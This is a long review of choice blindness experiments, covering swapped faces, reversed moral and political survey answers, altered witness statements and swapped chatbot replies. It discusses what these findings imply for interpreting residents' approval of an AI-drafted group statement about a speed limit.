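Someone who accepts such an answer may wrongly believe that she gave it. Or she may have reconsidered when she saw the new answer, in which case it is now her real opinion, even if she held a different one before. Researchers can seldom tell which has happened. A convener may not mind if members change their minds, but if an error in the draft led them to do so, their approval is not evidence that the draft accurately reported what they had said.

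### The swapped photographs

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the first choice blindness experiment, which had 120 participants. The experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, in some rounds, explained the choice.

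In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter had hidden a second card showing the other face behind each photograph. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve, so the participant picked up the photograph of the woman she had just turned down.

Participants reported 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, described the trick, and let people who thought they had noticed something pick out the photographs they suspected. Even with every later report counted, participants had detected at most 26% of the swaps.

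Participants missed the swaps equally often in pairs that independent raters had scored at 5.7 out of 10 for similarity and in pairs scored at 3.4, so the misses were not due to the faces looking alike. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but even then people reported no more than 27% of the swaps. In an earlier version on a computer, eye-tracking confirmed that participants looked at the faces both before and after choosing, and they still missed most of the changes.

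Of the people who missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had made one. A member's assurance that she would have spotted an alteration is therefore weak evidence that the text was not altered.

These participants had no reason to suspect a swap. Johansson and colleagues have "no doubt" that most people would have caught the swaps immediately if the task had been to look for them.

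### "Forbidden" becomes "permitted"

People seldom have to defend their taste in faces, so they may not keep close track of it. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions instead, and altered the wording of statements rather than a picture. This experiment is the closest to approving a pre-written text.

Researchers stopped 160 people in a park and gave each a questionnaire on a clipboard, with twelve statements over two pages to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper that hid reversed versions underneath. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard to continue to the second, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page. When they turned back, their ratings were beside statements with the opposite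 meaning. For example, the statement that large-scale government surveillance of email should be "forbidden" now read "permitted" instead.

The experimenter then asked her to read three of her answers aloud, two of which were now beside reversed statements. He checked each one by asking "so you do agree that...?" and asked her to explain it.

Participants corrected 41% of the reversals at the time. Hardly anyone worked out the trick, and those who saw that something was wrong usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two altered statements, counting reversals that they claimed afterwards to have noticed.

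Hall and colleagues expected people to be easier to fool about abstract principles than about concrete cases. They gave 81 people general statements, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The other 79 rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as email surveillance or hiding immigrants whom the government had ordered to leave. At the time, people corrected 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed cases. But people who had rated principles were more likely to say later that they had felt something was off. When these later reports were included, the totals were 44.4% and 50%, which did not differ reliably.

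Politically active people accounted for much of the gap at the time, because they caught more reversals when the statements concerned current issues. People who merely described their moral opinions as strong did no better than anyone else. In the speed-limit case, a resident who has campaigned for or against the limit is probably a better checker than one who considers her views firm.

People missed reversals even on matters where they had an opinion. The researchers excluded neutral ratings, since a 5 means the same beside either version of a statement. The reversals that people accepted had an average original rating of 2.8 or 7.2, depending on which side of the midpoint the person had chosen, so the switch moved their position by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, they missed 31.4% of the reversals.

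Participants did catch more reversals when they had given stronger ratings. However, the trick also moved strong ratings further, turning a 9 into a 1 but a 6 only into a 4, so either the strength of the opinion or the size of the change could explain the result. If size matters, residents should catch fewer changes like "accept" to "support" than these participants caught reversals. The photograph experiment suggests that size matters less. Neither study gives much reason to hope that small changes are easier to notice.

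McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) extended the method to religion in *I once was blind*. In three studies, a substantial share of participants endorsed and justified the reverse of what they had said on topics such as life after death. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to notice the reversal.

### Rereading one's own words

In these experiments people ticked a box or pointed at a picture, whereas members of the Habermas Machine's groups wrote out their opinions. People may remember their own sentences better than such choices. The best evidence on this concerns witnesses to a crime.

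In *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2017) showed students a short film of an assault and asked them to type up what they saw. The researchers then secretly altered up to four details in each statement, such as a bystander's hair colour or whether the attacker pushed the victim to the ground. Each student later reread the statement, and an interviewer asked about ten details, including the altered ones.

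| Time before rereading | Participants | Reported at the time | Including later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under half an hour | 29 | 74.4% | 89.0% |
| 48 hours | 40 | 75.0% | 88.0% |
| One month | 32 | 37.2% | 53.8% |

The researchers replaced one of the four details for the group that waited a month, but detection also fell when they analysed only the three details common to all the groups. People wrongly suspected only 23 unaltered details across the three experiments.

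At the two shorter delays, these rates are much higher than those for the photographs or the moral statements. Sagana and colleagues suggest that people remember what they write better because writing is slow enough for them to monitor it. Their witnesses could also check the text against the film, and the interviewer drew their attention to each altered detail. A resident reading about a speed limit can check the text only against her own opinion, and nobody draws her attention to the verb.

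The delay still matters for conveners. In the Habermas Machine's protocol, members see a draft within minutes of writing their opinions. A council that holds a meeting in May and emails the statement in June asks residents to check it after they have forgotten much of what they said.

It also matters whether members read the text or hear it. Sagana and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Christianson and colleagues, who interviewed people about a mock crime, made six changes while transcribing each interview and told the participants to look for mistakes. Participants who read the transcript aloud caught 71.6% of the changes, while those who listened to the experimenter read it caught 15%. This qualifies Johansson and colleagues' confidence that people who know to look will notice changes. It also suggests that members may miss errors when a convener reads the draft aloud and asks whether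 anyone objects.

### Judging replies written by a machine

In the preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested choice blindness with texts produced by a language model. Fifty online workers each picked the better chatbot reply in twenty pairs. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected reply and asked for a written reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected reply, under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected.

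Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none of their four. Participants' written reasons for swapped replies did not differ in length or timing from those for their real choices.

One question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose a reply that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a reply claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

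Wu sorted the written reasons by where their content came from:

- 21% drew on the swapped reply, as in the Lucifer case.
- 34.5% drew on the reply the participant had really chosen, though it was no longer on the screen.
- 35.5% were too vague to trace to either, such as "Good response. I like it".
- The remaining 9% were objections to the swap.

Wu interprets the reasons that drew on the original reply as a sign of implicit memory in people who could not say what had changed. A simpler explanation is that many of them typed their reason for the reply they had just chosen without rereading the page. If so, part of this 91% failure rate comes from people agreeing without reading.

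There are other reasons to treat the 9% figure with caution. The sample was only fifty people. The replies were unfamiliar, and participants had no stake in which was better. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many of the preferences may have been too weak to remember. The coding rule was also strict. Participants who criticised the displayed reply did not count as having detected the swap unless they said it was the wrong one. Language models did most of the classifying, and Wu says that checks by human raters would strengthen the results. A resident's opinion about the road outside her children's school should be firmer than a crowdworker's opinion of two chatbot replies, so 9% is probably an underestimate of how often she would notice a swap.

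It is also unclear how many of the silent participants noticed nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues report pupil measurements suggesting that some people detect a swap without saying so, and nine of Wu's participants described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards although they had not objected to any swap.

### Reasons made up after the fact

Conveners often invite comments along with votes, and thoughtful comments in favour seem much better evidence than votes alone. If 30 residents explain why they agree with the statement, it is natural to conclude that they hold the view it expresses.

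The explanations people gave in these experiments make this doubtful. Psychologists call it confabulation when somebody sincerely gives reasons that cannot have been the real ones. One participant in the photograph experiment had picked a blonde woman, received the picture of a dark-haired one, and said the dark hair was the reason for the choice. Johansson and colleagues had three raters compare explanations of swapped and unswapped choices without knowing which were which. The explanations did not differ in how emotional, specific or certain they were. Participants also did not say less or laugh more when they defended a face they had turned down.

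Hall and colleagues found the same with moral arguments. They removed every mention of the rating from the transcripts and asked three raters to judge which side each person was arguing for. For at least one altered statement, 53% of participants argued against their original position clearly enough that all three raters agreed. Participants also argued more strongly when the altered rating showed strong agreement than when it showed mild agreement.

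Not every explanation was invented. Some participants holding the wrong photograph gave a reason that fitted only the woman they had chosen, for example that she smiled, when the woman in the picture looked solemn. Most explanations, such as a remark about a nice face, could apply to either woman. A participant who made a new choice on the spot may also have had genuine reasons for it.

The idea that people's explanations of their own behaviour may be guesses is older than choice blindness. In an experiment reported by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people instead cited differences in quality that did not exist. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as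 a way to take up that work again. Its advantage is that the researcher knows what each person chose and can sometimes prove that a particular explanation is wrong.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a supportive comment indicates that a draft is faithful. In Hall and colleagues' experiment, people accepted about 59% of the reversed statements when asked to explain them. On the generous assumption that everyone accepts and defends an unaltered statement, a defence has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 (1/0.59). By the same reasoning, Wu's figures give 1.1 (1/0.91). A sceptic who thought there was a one in three chance that the draft was unfaithful would lower it to 23% after a defence worth 1.7, and to 31% after one worth 1.1. These ratios are rough upper limits for one person's comment, given alterations of the kinds tested. Each further comment adds less evidence if one well-chosen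 phrase in the draft leads everyone to the same reason.

What a comment says can be more useful than whether it is favourable. Suppose three residents comment on the altered sentence, in which most of them "support" the limit:

> Good idea, the kids cross there every morning.

> Nice to see how many of us are properly behind this.

> Fine by me, as long as they look at it again next year.

A convener who counts comments will find three in favour. The first resident's comment would fit either version, and the second resident bases her point on the altered verb. The third approves but attaches the condition that the draft dropped. He hasn't objected and may not have noticed the change, but his comment gives the convener a reason to reread the original opinions. If Wu is right that people often write from their first choice without noticing the swap, such comments may be fairly common, and a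 tally of approvals would miss them all.

### How sign-off differs from these experiments

Approving a group statement resembles choice blindness, but the statement is not presented as the member's own answer. The experimenters in effect told participants "you said this", while a draft group statement begins "most of us". Objecting should therefore be easier, because a member can disagree with the group's sentence without embarrassment, while a participant who rejects an answer in her own handwriting has to admit to a slip or a change of mind.

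Some processes could recreate the experiment almost exactly. Suppose the council's machine first summarised each resident's opinion in one line and asked her to confirm it. A resident who had said she could accept a 20 mph limit only if it was reviewed might be asked, "You would support a 20 mph limit, to be reviewed after a year. Is that right?" She would be looking at an altered version of her own answer.

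A member reading an ordinary group statement also knows that it is a synthesis, which probably makes errors harder to catch. Hall and colleagues' participants expected the page to match their own views, so a mismatch meant there was an error, and those who noticed it corrected it. A resident expects the statement to differ somewhat from her own view. If "support" is stronger than anything she would have said, she can conclude that her neighbours were keener than she was and see no reason to report the difference.

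A member of a Habermas Machine group also gives a single rating to a draft of about 126 words that contains many claims, whereas Hall and colleagues' participants read one sentence aloud and heard it repeated as a question. She may dislike one clause and still approve of the draft because she agrees with most of it.

A convener who has collected written opinions can put each member's own words beside the draft, and this could help greatly. The experimenters had to hide the original answer, under a sleeve or on the back of a clipboard, or their trick would have failed. Wu's participants had seen both replies side by side less than a second before the page changed, but once only one reply remained on the screen, they did not flag 91% of the swaps.

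## Failing to notice or failing to object

A participant who accepts an altered answer without objecting may have missed the change, or may have noticed it and kept quiet (covert detection). Most choice blindness experiments treat the two cases alike, because the researchers infer what participants noticed from whether they complained.

The original experiments could not separate failing to notice from failing to object, because nobody asked participants to report errors. Asking would have revealed the trick. A participant who noticed the swap had to interrupt her task and tell the researcher he had handed her the wrong photograph, or else keep quiet and say something about the face. The questions at the end gave her another chance to object, but by then she had already explained a choice she knew she had not made. She may have found that awkward to admit, or have forgotten which photographs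 looked wrong.

### Pupils, memory and reasons for silence

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for signs of noticing that do not depend on a complaint. In two computer experiments with 64 people in total, they measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise.

In one experiment, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one in each pair they thought had scored higher in a competition. After some choices, the screen showed a single photograph for five seconds, and participants explained aloud why they had chosen it. Eight times, the photograph shown was the one they had rejected. The other experiment used the same method with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces, the kind of picture used in the founding experiment.

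At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and gave participants a sheet showing all the pairs in a new order. Participants marked the pairs they thought the computer had swapped and, if they had kept quiet about any, said why.

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Number of swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at the time | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Marked on the sheet afterwards | 84.5% | 43.5% |
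| Neither reported nor marked | 7.0% | 26.1% |
| Unreported swaps marked afterwards | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Unswapped pairs marked by mistake | 3.3% | 8.7% |

People stayed silent about many swapped colour photographs that they could later point out. Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap, yet they marked as many afterwards as everyone else. Only ten people mentioned the first swap, although 31 later marked it. Participants became more willing to object as the swaps accumulated, but a member who approves a single draft has only one chance to object, so the first swap is closest to her situation.

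Nine of the ten silent participants said they thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Of thirteen others who explained why they had not objected to some swaps, eleven thought they had pressed the wrong key and seven suspected a fault in the experiment. One participant reacted to a swapped photograph with "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for choosing it.

Some people may have noticed a swap and not minded. One participant called the decision "50:50" while explaining a photograph they later marked as swapped. In both experiments, people reported more swaps when they had been confident in their choice.

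Participants' pupils widened more at swapped photographs than at unswapped ones, whether or not they reported the swap. A rule based only on pupil size correctly classified photographs as swapped or unswapped 65.5% of the time in the colour experiment and 60.8% in the face experiment, but it did no better than chance at separating reported swaps from unreported ones. Grassi and colleagues conclude that their results suggest "no failure of detection" and that people hesitate to report what they have seen.

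### Why the conclusion goes too far

The memory sheet may overstate what people noticed at the time, because it showed both photographs in each pair. Someone who had missed a swap could remember talking about one picture, see that she preferred the other, and infer the swap. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Participants' own claims to have noticed are even weaker evidence. In the face experiment, 11 of 20 people mentioned the wrong pictures before the researchers explained the trick, but all 22 who answered the question afterwards said they had noticed. Some of them were probably relying on hindsight.

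With faces, however, the sheet also understates what people noticed, because participants marked only 52.7% of the swaps they had reported aloud. Suppose they were equally forgetful about the swaps they had noticed in silence, and marked the ones they had missed as often as they wrongly marked unswapped pairs. The share of unreported swaps they had noticed would then be

(0.294 − 0.087) / (0.527 − 0.087) ≈ 0.47

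or about half. This is a rough estimate, but it leaves many face swaps that people really missed.

The pupil measurements can't show whether people failed to notice the swap or failed to object to it, either. The colour experiment produced only 16 usable trials, from 11 people, in which a participant had neither reported the swap nor marked it. Pupils did not reliably widen in those trials, but a real effect could easily go undetected in so few. With faces, pupils did widen even when people neither reported nor marked the swap. Perhaps those people noticed and forgot, or perhaps pupils can react to a mismatch that never reaches awareness. The small groups also weaken the finding that pupils responded alike to reported and unreported swaps.

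The odds of reporting a swap between similarly attractive faces were 0.28 times those for dissimilar faces, whereas Johansson and colleagues had found no effect of similarity. For the colour photographs, it made no difference whether the two pictures had similar competition scores. But people remembered colour photographs much better than unfamiliar faces, which suggests that part of the classic result comes from using forgettable pictures.

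Grassi and colleagues have good evidence that covert detection is common in computer experiments with many swaps. They expect it to occur in experiments with cards and clipboards too, but did not test this.

### Evidence that people really miss alterations

The group at Lund University that discovered choice blindness had already argued against covert detection. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, a doctoral thesis from the group, describes an online experiment in which 200 people chose between faces and saw the wrong face eight times. The half who did not know about the swaps missed 58% of them. The others knew that swaps would occur and had been told to catch them, but still missed 24%.

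Politeness can hardly explain that 24%, because the task was to report swaps. People who do not expect a swap presumably notice no more than people who are looking for one. If so, at least 24 of the 58 percentage points, or about 41% of the misses, were real failures to notice. The remaining 59% is an upper limit on covert detection in this task, because it also includes people who would have noticed if they had been looking. That limit is not far below Grassi and colleagues' estimate that 65.5% of the unreported swaps in their two experiments were covert detections.

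The two teams also describe the same earlier studies differently. According to Vogel, an eye-tracking study by Pärnamets and colleagues found very little difference in pupil size between missed swaps and ordinary trials. Grassi and colleagues say it found wider pupils on all the swaps, including unreported ones. They also cite a Lund brain-scanning study as evidence that swaps activate regions involved in surprise and error monitoring. Vogel, who ran that study on 57 people, found this activity when people reported a swap but no increase when they did not. This is some evidence against widespread covert detection, although a scanner can fail to pick up a weak response.

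If people keep quiet to please the researcher, those who score high on questionnaires measuring compliance or the wish to make a good impression should report fewer swaps. Vogel lists five studies that found no such link, but Grassi and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

Even if no study had found a link with compliance, covert detection would still be possible. Compliance scales measure a general tendency to go along with other people, but Grassi and colleagues' participants mostly said they had blamed themselves or misunderstood the experiment. Someone who thinks she pressed the wrong key has no reason to object, even if she is assertive.

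### When people have reason to doubt the organiser

People might report more errors if they thought the organiser was likely to make them. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea in three experiments. It is a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study's plan before the results were known.

In the first experiment, 77 university students chose between faces on a computer and explained each choice by clicking one of seven buttons. Six buttons named features such as "Eyes", and the seventh was labelled "I chose the other card". The computer swapped the faces in rounds 7, 10 and 14. After round 8, a fake Windows error appeared for two of the three groups, who went to get help. An actor playing the researcher spent three minutes fixing it. He acted self-assured with one group and told the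 other that he lacked the skills for this sort of problem.

| Share reporting the swap | Before the fault | Soon after the fault | Last swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent researcher | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| Incompetent researcher | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| No fault | 13% | 13% | 29% |

The groups were alike before the fault, so the researcher's apparent incompetence probably caused the jump to 44%, which is about a dozen people in a group of 27. By the last swap, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, partly because the group that saw no fault had started to catch more swaps.

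In the second experiment, 41 students chatted in the waiting room with the same actor, who now posed as another participant and either praised or criticized the laboratory. At the first swap, 25% of those who had heard criticism spoke up, compared with none of those who had heard praise. At the last swap, the rates were 15% and 14.3%, respectively.

The third experiment recruited 442 people online and varied only the welcome message, which described the research team as more or less experienced. Participants who were told the team was less experienced again reported the swap more often, but only at the first swap. The difference was significant on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction, but would not have reached the usual threshold on a two-sided test. A line or two in a welcome message probably has a small effect.

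Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a vague sense that something is wrong, that people speak up only when this feeling is strong enough, and that doubts about the researcher lower the threshold. In the second and third experiments, participants who had reason for doubt also reported slightly more swaps that had not happened, as one would expect if they were readier to suspect errors. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* (Vogel, Johansson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar model, in which people accept a wrong outcome when their belief that the feedback is reliable outweighs the signs of a mismatch.

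These results allow an estimate of how strongly approval indicates that participants were shown the face they chose. Approval here means any answer except "I chose the other card." Soon after the fault in the first experiment, 56% of the incompetent researcher's participants approved a swapped face, while 97.8% of their answers after the fault approved an unswapped one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7 (0.978/0.56). For the competent researcher's participants it is 1.1 (0.985/0.89), so approval from people who trusted the researcher was almost no evidence that the face was the right one.

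A resident who reads in a council's statement that most of her neighbours "support" the limit, but seems to remember a less enthusiastic meeting, has to decide whether the text or her memory is wrong. The better the council's reputation, the more likely she is to blame her memory. Trust can also build up during the process. In Vogel's online experiment, participants who did not know about the swaps were less likely to catch the first one if it came after a longer run of accurate feedback. People might therefore check a convener's sixth statement less carefully if the first five were accurate.

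Conveners can truthfully say that the drafting model makes mistakes, without pretending to be incompetent themselves. But a general warning may have little effect. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2018 study of eyewitnesses in which warning people beforehand that errors might occur did not significantly raise detection, though it may have made them quicker. Vogel's participants were told that errors would occur and that their job was to find them, a much stronger instruction.

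### Which alterations people correct

Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, tried to predict who would correct an altered answer. They asked 118 people in Sweden about twelve political issues, such as whether to abolish the monarchy. Participants used a tablet to mark each answer on a line from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". They then explained six of their answers, three of which the tablet had moved to the opposite side of the midpoint. When a participant said something looked wrong, the experimenter told her she could change the answer.

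People corrected 58.4% of the altered answers. Twenty-seven people corrected all three, and fifteen corrected none.

The researchers had measured several things that might explain the difference:

- **Extremity:** how far the original answer was from the midpoint.
- **Centrality:** how important the issue was to the person.
- **Commitment:** how sure she was of her view.
- **Personality:** how much she valued being consistent, and how much she enjoyed effortful thinking.
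- **Politics:** how interested and involved in politics she was.

Only extremity clearly predicted correction. The estimate for commitment was positive but uncertain, and a study of this size could have missed modest effects. Still, the result fits Hall and colleagues' finding that people who call their opinions strong are no better than others at catching an alteration.

Hall and colleagues' clipboard study left open whether people correct strong answers more often because they hold the opinion strongly or because the change is larger. Strandberg and colleagues' experiment also helps with this question. Their tablet moved each altered answer to a random point on the other side of the midpoint. The distance past the midpoint had only a small and uncertain effect on whether people corrected the answer, so the strength of the original answer seems to matter more.

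This is a problem for the residents who would accept a 20 mph limit if the council reviews it. They hold the mildest views, so they are probably the least likely to correct the sentence that leaves out their condition.

People who corrected an altered answer rarely accused anybody of tampering. They said they had misread something or made a mistake in 36.8% of cases, blamed the equipment in 33.9%, and said they had changed their minds in 29.2%. Larger alterations made people more likely to blame themselves. A council may therefore receive an objection phrased as an apology, such as "Sorry, I must have misunderstood, but I wouldn't go as far as support." A convener who files this under "resident misunderstood" could overlook an error in the draft.

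McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, tested a decision with more serious consequences in real life. They asked 100 people in Ireland to build pension portfolios by choosing three to six funds from a list and dividing an imaginary investment among them. In the second round, an experimenter replaced one chosen fund with a similar one before showing participants their portfolios. In the fourth round, the replacement was much more or much less risky than the original.

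Participants detected 24.5% of the similar replacements and 33.8% of the dissimilar ones. The experiment ended for each person at the first detection, so the second figure excludes anyone who had already caught a similar replacement. It rises to 50% if we assume they would have caught the dissimilar one too. Participants who took longer and knew more about finance detected more replacements, and those with larger portfolios detected slightly fewer.

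Finding one wrong fund among several correct ones is more like checking a group statement than comparing two faces is. The results also count against the idea that nearly everyone notices and keeps quiet. After the last round, the experimenters asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether the participant had noticed that the portfolio options had been switched. These questions revealed only six detections. Some people may have been too embarrassed to admit that they had noticed, but Grassi and colleagues' participants readily admitted it, although they also had to admit to staying silent.

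Half of the participants had read a warning that employers might cheat staff by changing their pension choices without consent. Those who read it detected fewer replacements, but the difference was tiny. The warning was about employers rather than the researchers, which may be why it didn't help.

People detect changes more often with some kinds of material than with others. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of the swaps. In another, people caught almost all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. Both studies involved things people know well, whereas a resident's view of a speed limit may be much less definite.

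How a researcher asks for reasons can also make a large difference. Marchant and colleagues report that Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) found a detection rate of 33% without an elicitation interview and 80% with one. In these interviews, a researcher helps the participant recall, step by step, how she made her choice. The interview could refresh her memory of the choice or make it easier for her to say that something is wrong, but we can't tell which from the two percentages. Either effect would help a convener, but interviewing each of 40 residents would take far more time than emailing them.

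### The same count, different remedies

Suppose the council sends out the sentence with "support" in it and 36 of the 40 residents approve. Perhaps 30 missed the change and six noticed it but let it pass, or perhaps the reverse. Either way, the approval rate is 90%, and the likelihood ratio is the same because it depends on how many people approve an altered text, not on why. The dispute between the two teams therefore hardly affects how the council should interpret the number of approvals.

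Whether residents failed to notice the change or failed to object to it matters for what the council should do next. If 30 residents missed the change, they need help comparing the draft with what they said. The council could put each resident's own words beside the draft, or send the draft while people still remember the meeting well. Asking more warmly for objections would achieve little, since these residents don't know that anything changed.

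If 30 residents noticed the change and kept quiet, showing them their own words would mostly tell them what they already know. They may have assumed that they misremembered the meeting, that official statements are always worded a little strongly, or that nobody else objected. The council has to make objecting as easy as approving. An "approve" button beside an empty comment box makes objecting harder, because approving takes one click and objecting means writing a complaint. The council could instead ask every resident which sentence least fits her opinion. A resident could then name the sentence about the limit by answering the same question as everybody else, without accusing the council of anything.

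The drawback is that residents would also name sentences in a faithful statement, so the council would have to check their answers against the original opinions. The pattern of answers would still be informative. If most residents picked the altered sentence when asked, many had probably noticed it already or needed only a prompt to notice it. If their answers were scattered evenly across the text, they had missed the change.

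## Lasting attitude change after accepting an altered answer

A council that is unsure what its residents' approval of a statement means could survey them a few weeks later, but the survey is an independent check only if approving the statement did not change their opinions. A resident who would merely have accepted a 20 mph limit near schools may come to support it because she approved a sentence that said she did. If most residents changed their opinions in this way, the survey results would match the altered sentence, and the council would wrongly conclude that the sentence had been accurate when they approved it.

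### Voters with the other side's answers

In the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 general election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues tested whether altered answers could change how people intended to vote (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Each of 160 voters marked on a 100 mm line which of two rival coalitions they favoured and how firmly. They then rated twelve statements on issues that divided the coalitions, such as whether to raise petrol taxes.

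For 113 of the voters, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other coalition and stuck it over the real one. He asked them to explain some of the answers, added up all twelve with them, and asked them to explain the total. Then he asked again how they meant to vote. The other 47 went through the same steps with their real answers.

Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. 92% of participants ended up with a total that put them in the wrong camp, and all of them accepted it as their own. Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the altered total, compared with 1.7 mm in the group whose answers were not altered.

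Hall and colleagues conclude that as many as 48% were willing to consider changing coalition, although polls at the time found at most 10% open to doing so. That 48% includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment. About 35% changed their position: 10% switched sides completely, 19% went from a firm choice to undecided, and 6% went from undecided to picking a side. This is still a large change for a few minutes' conversation, but the researchers explained the trick straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether it would have lasted until polling day.

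### No change in Argentina

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted the experiment for Argentina's 2015 presidential election and found no such change. In the version closest to the Swedish one, trained magicians questioned 56 people in Buenos Aires. Participants missed 60% of the altered answers they had to explain, but nobody who had named a candidate at the start switched to another. People said that they could never vote for the other party, or that the questions left out what mattered to them.

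In an online version, 3,106 people finished a survey that altered two answers for each person in the main group. The website then told the participants that a complex algorithm had found them closer to the candidate they opposed. Voting intentions changed for 5% of the main group and 3.9% of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The small size of the Buenos Aires sample probably doesn't explain the result. If 10% of people were ready to switch, as in Sweden, a group of 56 would produce no switches less than 1% of the time. Differences in method may explain more. The Swedes could slide along a line towards "undecided", as many of those who moved did, whereas the Argentines chose from a short list of options. The online alterations also moved answers only just past the midpoint, and the verdict came from an unexplained algorithm instead of a sum that participants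 had watched being added up. The Swedish researchers also took their statements from the coalitions' official platforms, while the Argentine candidates had published no detailed ones, so Argentines could more easily dismiss the verdict.

In the online experiment, participants also rated their confidence in each answer before they could change it. Their confidence averaged 74.2 out of 100 for altered answers they let stand and 80.4 for unaltered answers of similar strength. Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection", though the result would be the same if people had noticed something and let it pass. A convener could ask members how confident they are in the statement they have approved. However, a six-point gap between group averages is too small to support conclusions about one resident, and the council would have no rating of a faithful version to compare with hers.

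### The same questions a week later

The best evidence on lasting change comes from two experiments by Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. The first had 140 participants, recruited at Lund University, and the second had 232. Participants answered the same kind of tablet survey as in the 2019 study of who corrects altered answers, with proposals such as returning schools to state control. The experimenter went through four answers with each participant, including two that the tablet had altered.

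Half of the participants only confirmed each answer by reading the proposal aloud and saying whether they agreed and how strongly. The other half also explained why they held that view. Everyone could change an answer by pressing a button. Participants rated the same issues again on paper a few minutes later and once more about a week later. The researchers revealed the trick after the last rating.

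Participants accepted about half of the altered answers (51.6% and 49.6%). The table gives the average shift towards the altered position on a 100-point scale, rounded from the researchers' combined estimates for both experiments.

| | Only confirmed the answer | Also gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, minutes later | 20 | 30 |
| Accepted, a week later | 10 | 20 |
| Corrected, minutes later | 3 | 4 |
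| Corrected, a week later | 2 | 2 |

In the first experiment, 73% of the accepted alterations led people to rate the issue on the altered side of the midpoint a few minutes later, and 41% still did after a week. In the second, the figures were 67% and 47%. Between 11% and 17% of unaltered answers also crossed the midpoint.

These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because people with the least settled opinions were the most likely to accept an alteration and may also be the easiest to move. Comparing all altered answers, including the corrected ones, with the unaltered ones is safer. By that comparison, the alteration moved people by 12 or 13 points within minutes and by about 5 to 7 points after a week, which is still notable for one short exchange. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation moved attitudes towards transgender people by around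 10 points.

The same caution applies to the extra effect of giving reasons. It was large among accepted answers in both experiments, but across all altered answers it was only about three points and not statistically significant. People who had to give reasons corrected about 55% of the alterations, compared with about 45% for those who only confirmed their answers. This gap was not statistically significant in either experiment, but it suggests that asking for reasons helps some people catch the error and pushes the rest further towards the altered answer.

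Among people who accepted an alteration, the length of their explanation made no difference to how far their opinion later moved. But among those who corrected one, the longer they had spent on the altered answer, the further their opinion later moved towards it. The researchers had the impression that these people had often begun to argue for the altered position before they realised it wasn't theirs. A member who starts defending a sentence and then objects to it may therefore still move slightly towards the view it expresses.

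### Moving people towards the middle

All of these experiments moved people from one side to the other, whereas a drafted group statement is more likely to place members near the middle. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) tested a move toward the middle in *Depolarizing American voters*. Before the 2016 presidential election, they asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on twelve traits, such as experience and courage, and moved the most one-sided ratings closer to the midpoint. Participants corrected 12% of the altered ratings they had to explain. When the experimenter told them that their total was "open-minded" and asked why, 94% accepted and justified it. One man who had strongly favoured Trump said he felt both candidates were "in the middle" and that he didn't really stand for either.

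In a larger online version, participants corrected 41% of the alterations, and 71% of Clinton supporters and 73% of Trump supporters justified the total. They may have been more willing to do so because "open-minded" is a compliment, and the researchers suggest that a label such as "wishy-washy" might have produced different results.

The alterations didn't change what people thought of the candidates overall. In New York, the altered group saw as large a gap in competence between Clinton and Trump as the control group did, and online the two groups had similar candidate preferences. The researchers did not follow up with participants. Together with the Argentine results, these findings suggest that accepting altered answers can change a person's view on the issue in question without changing wider loyalties. An effect this narrow could still matter to the council, because it asks its residents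 about one speed limit.

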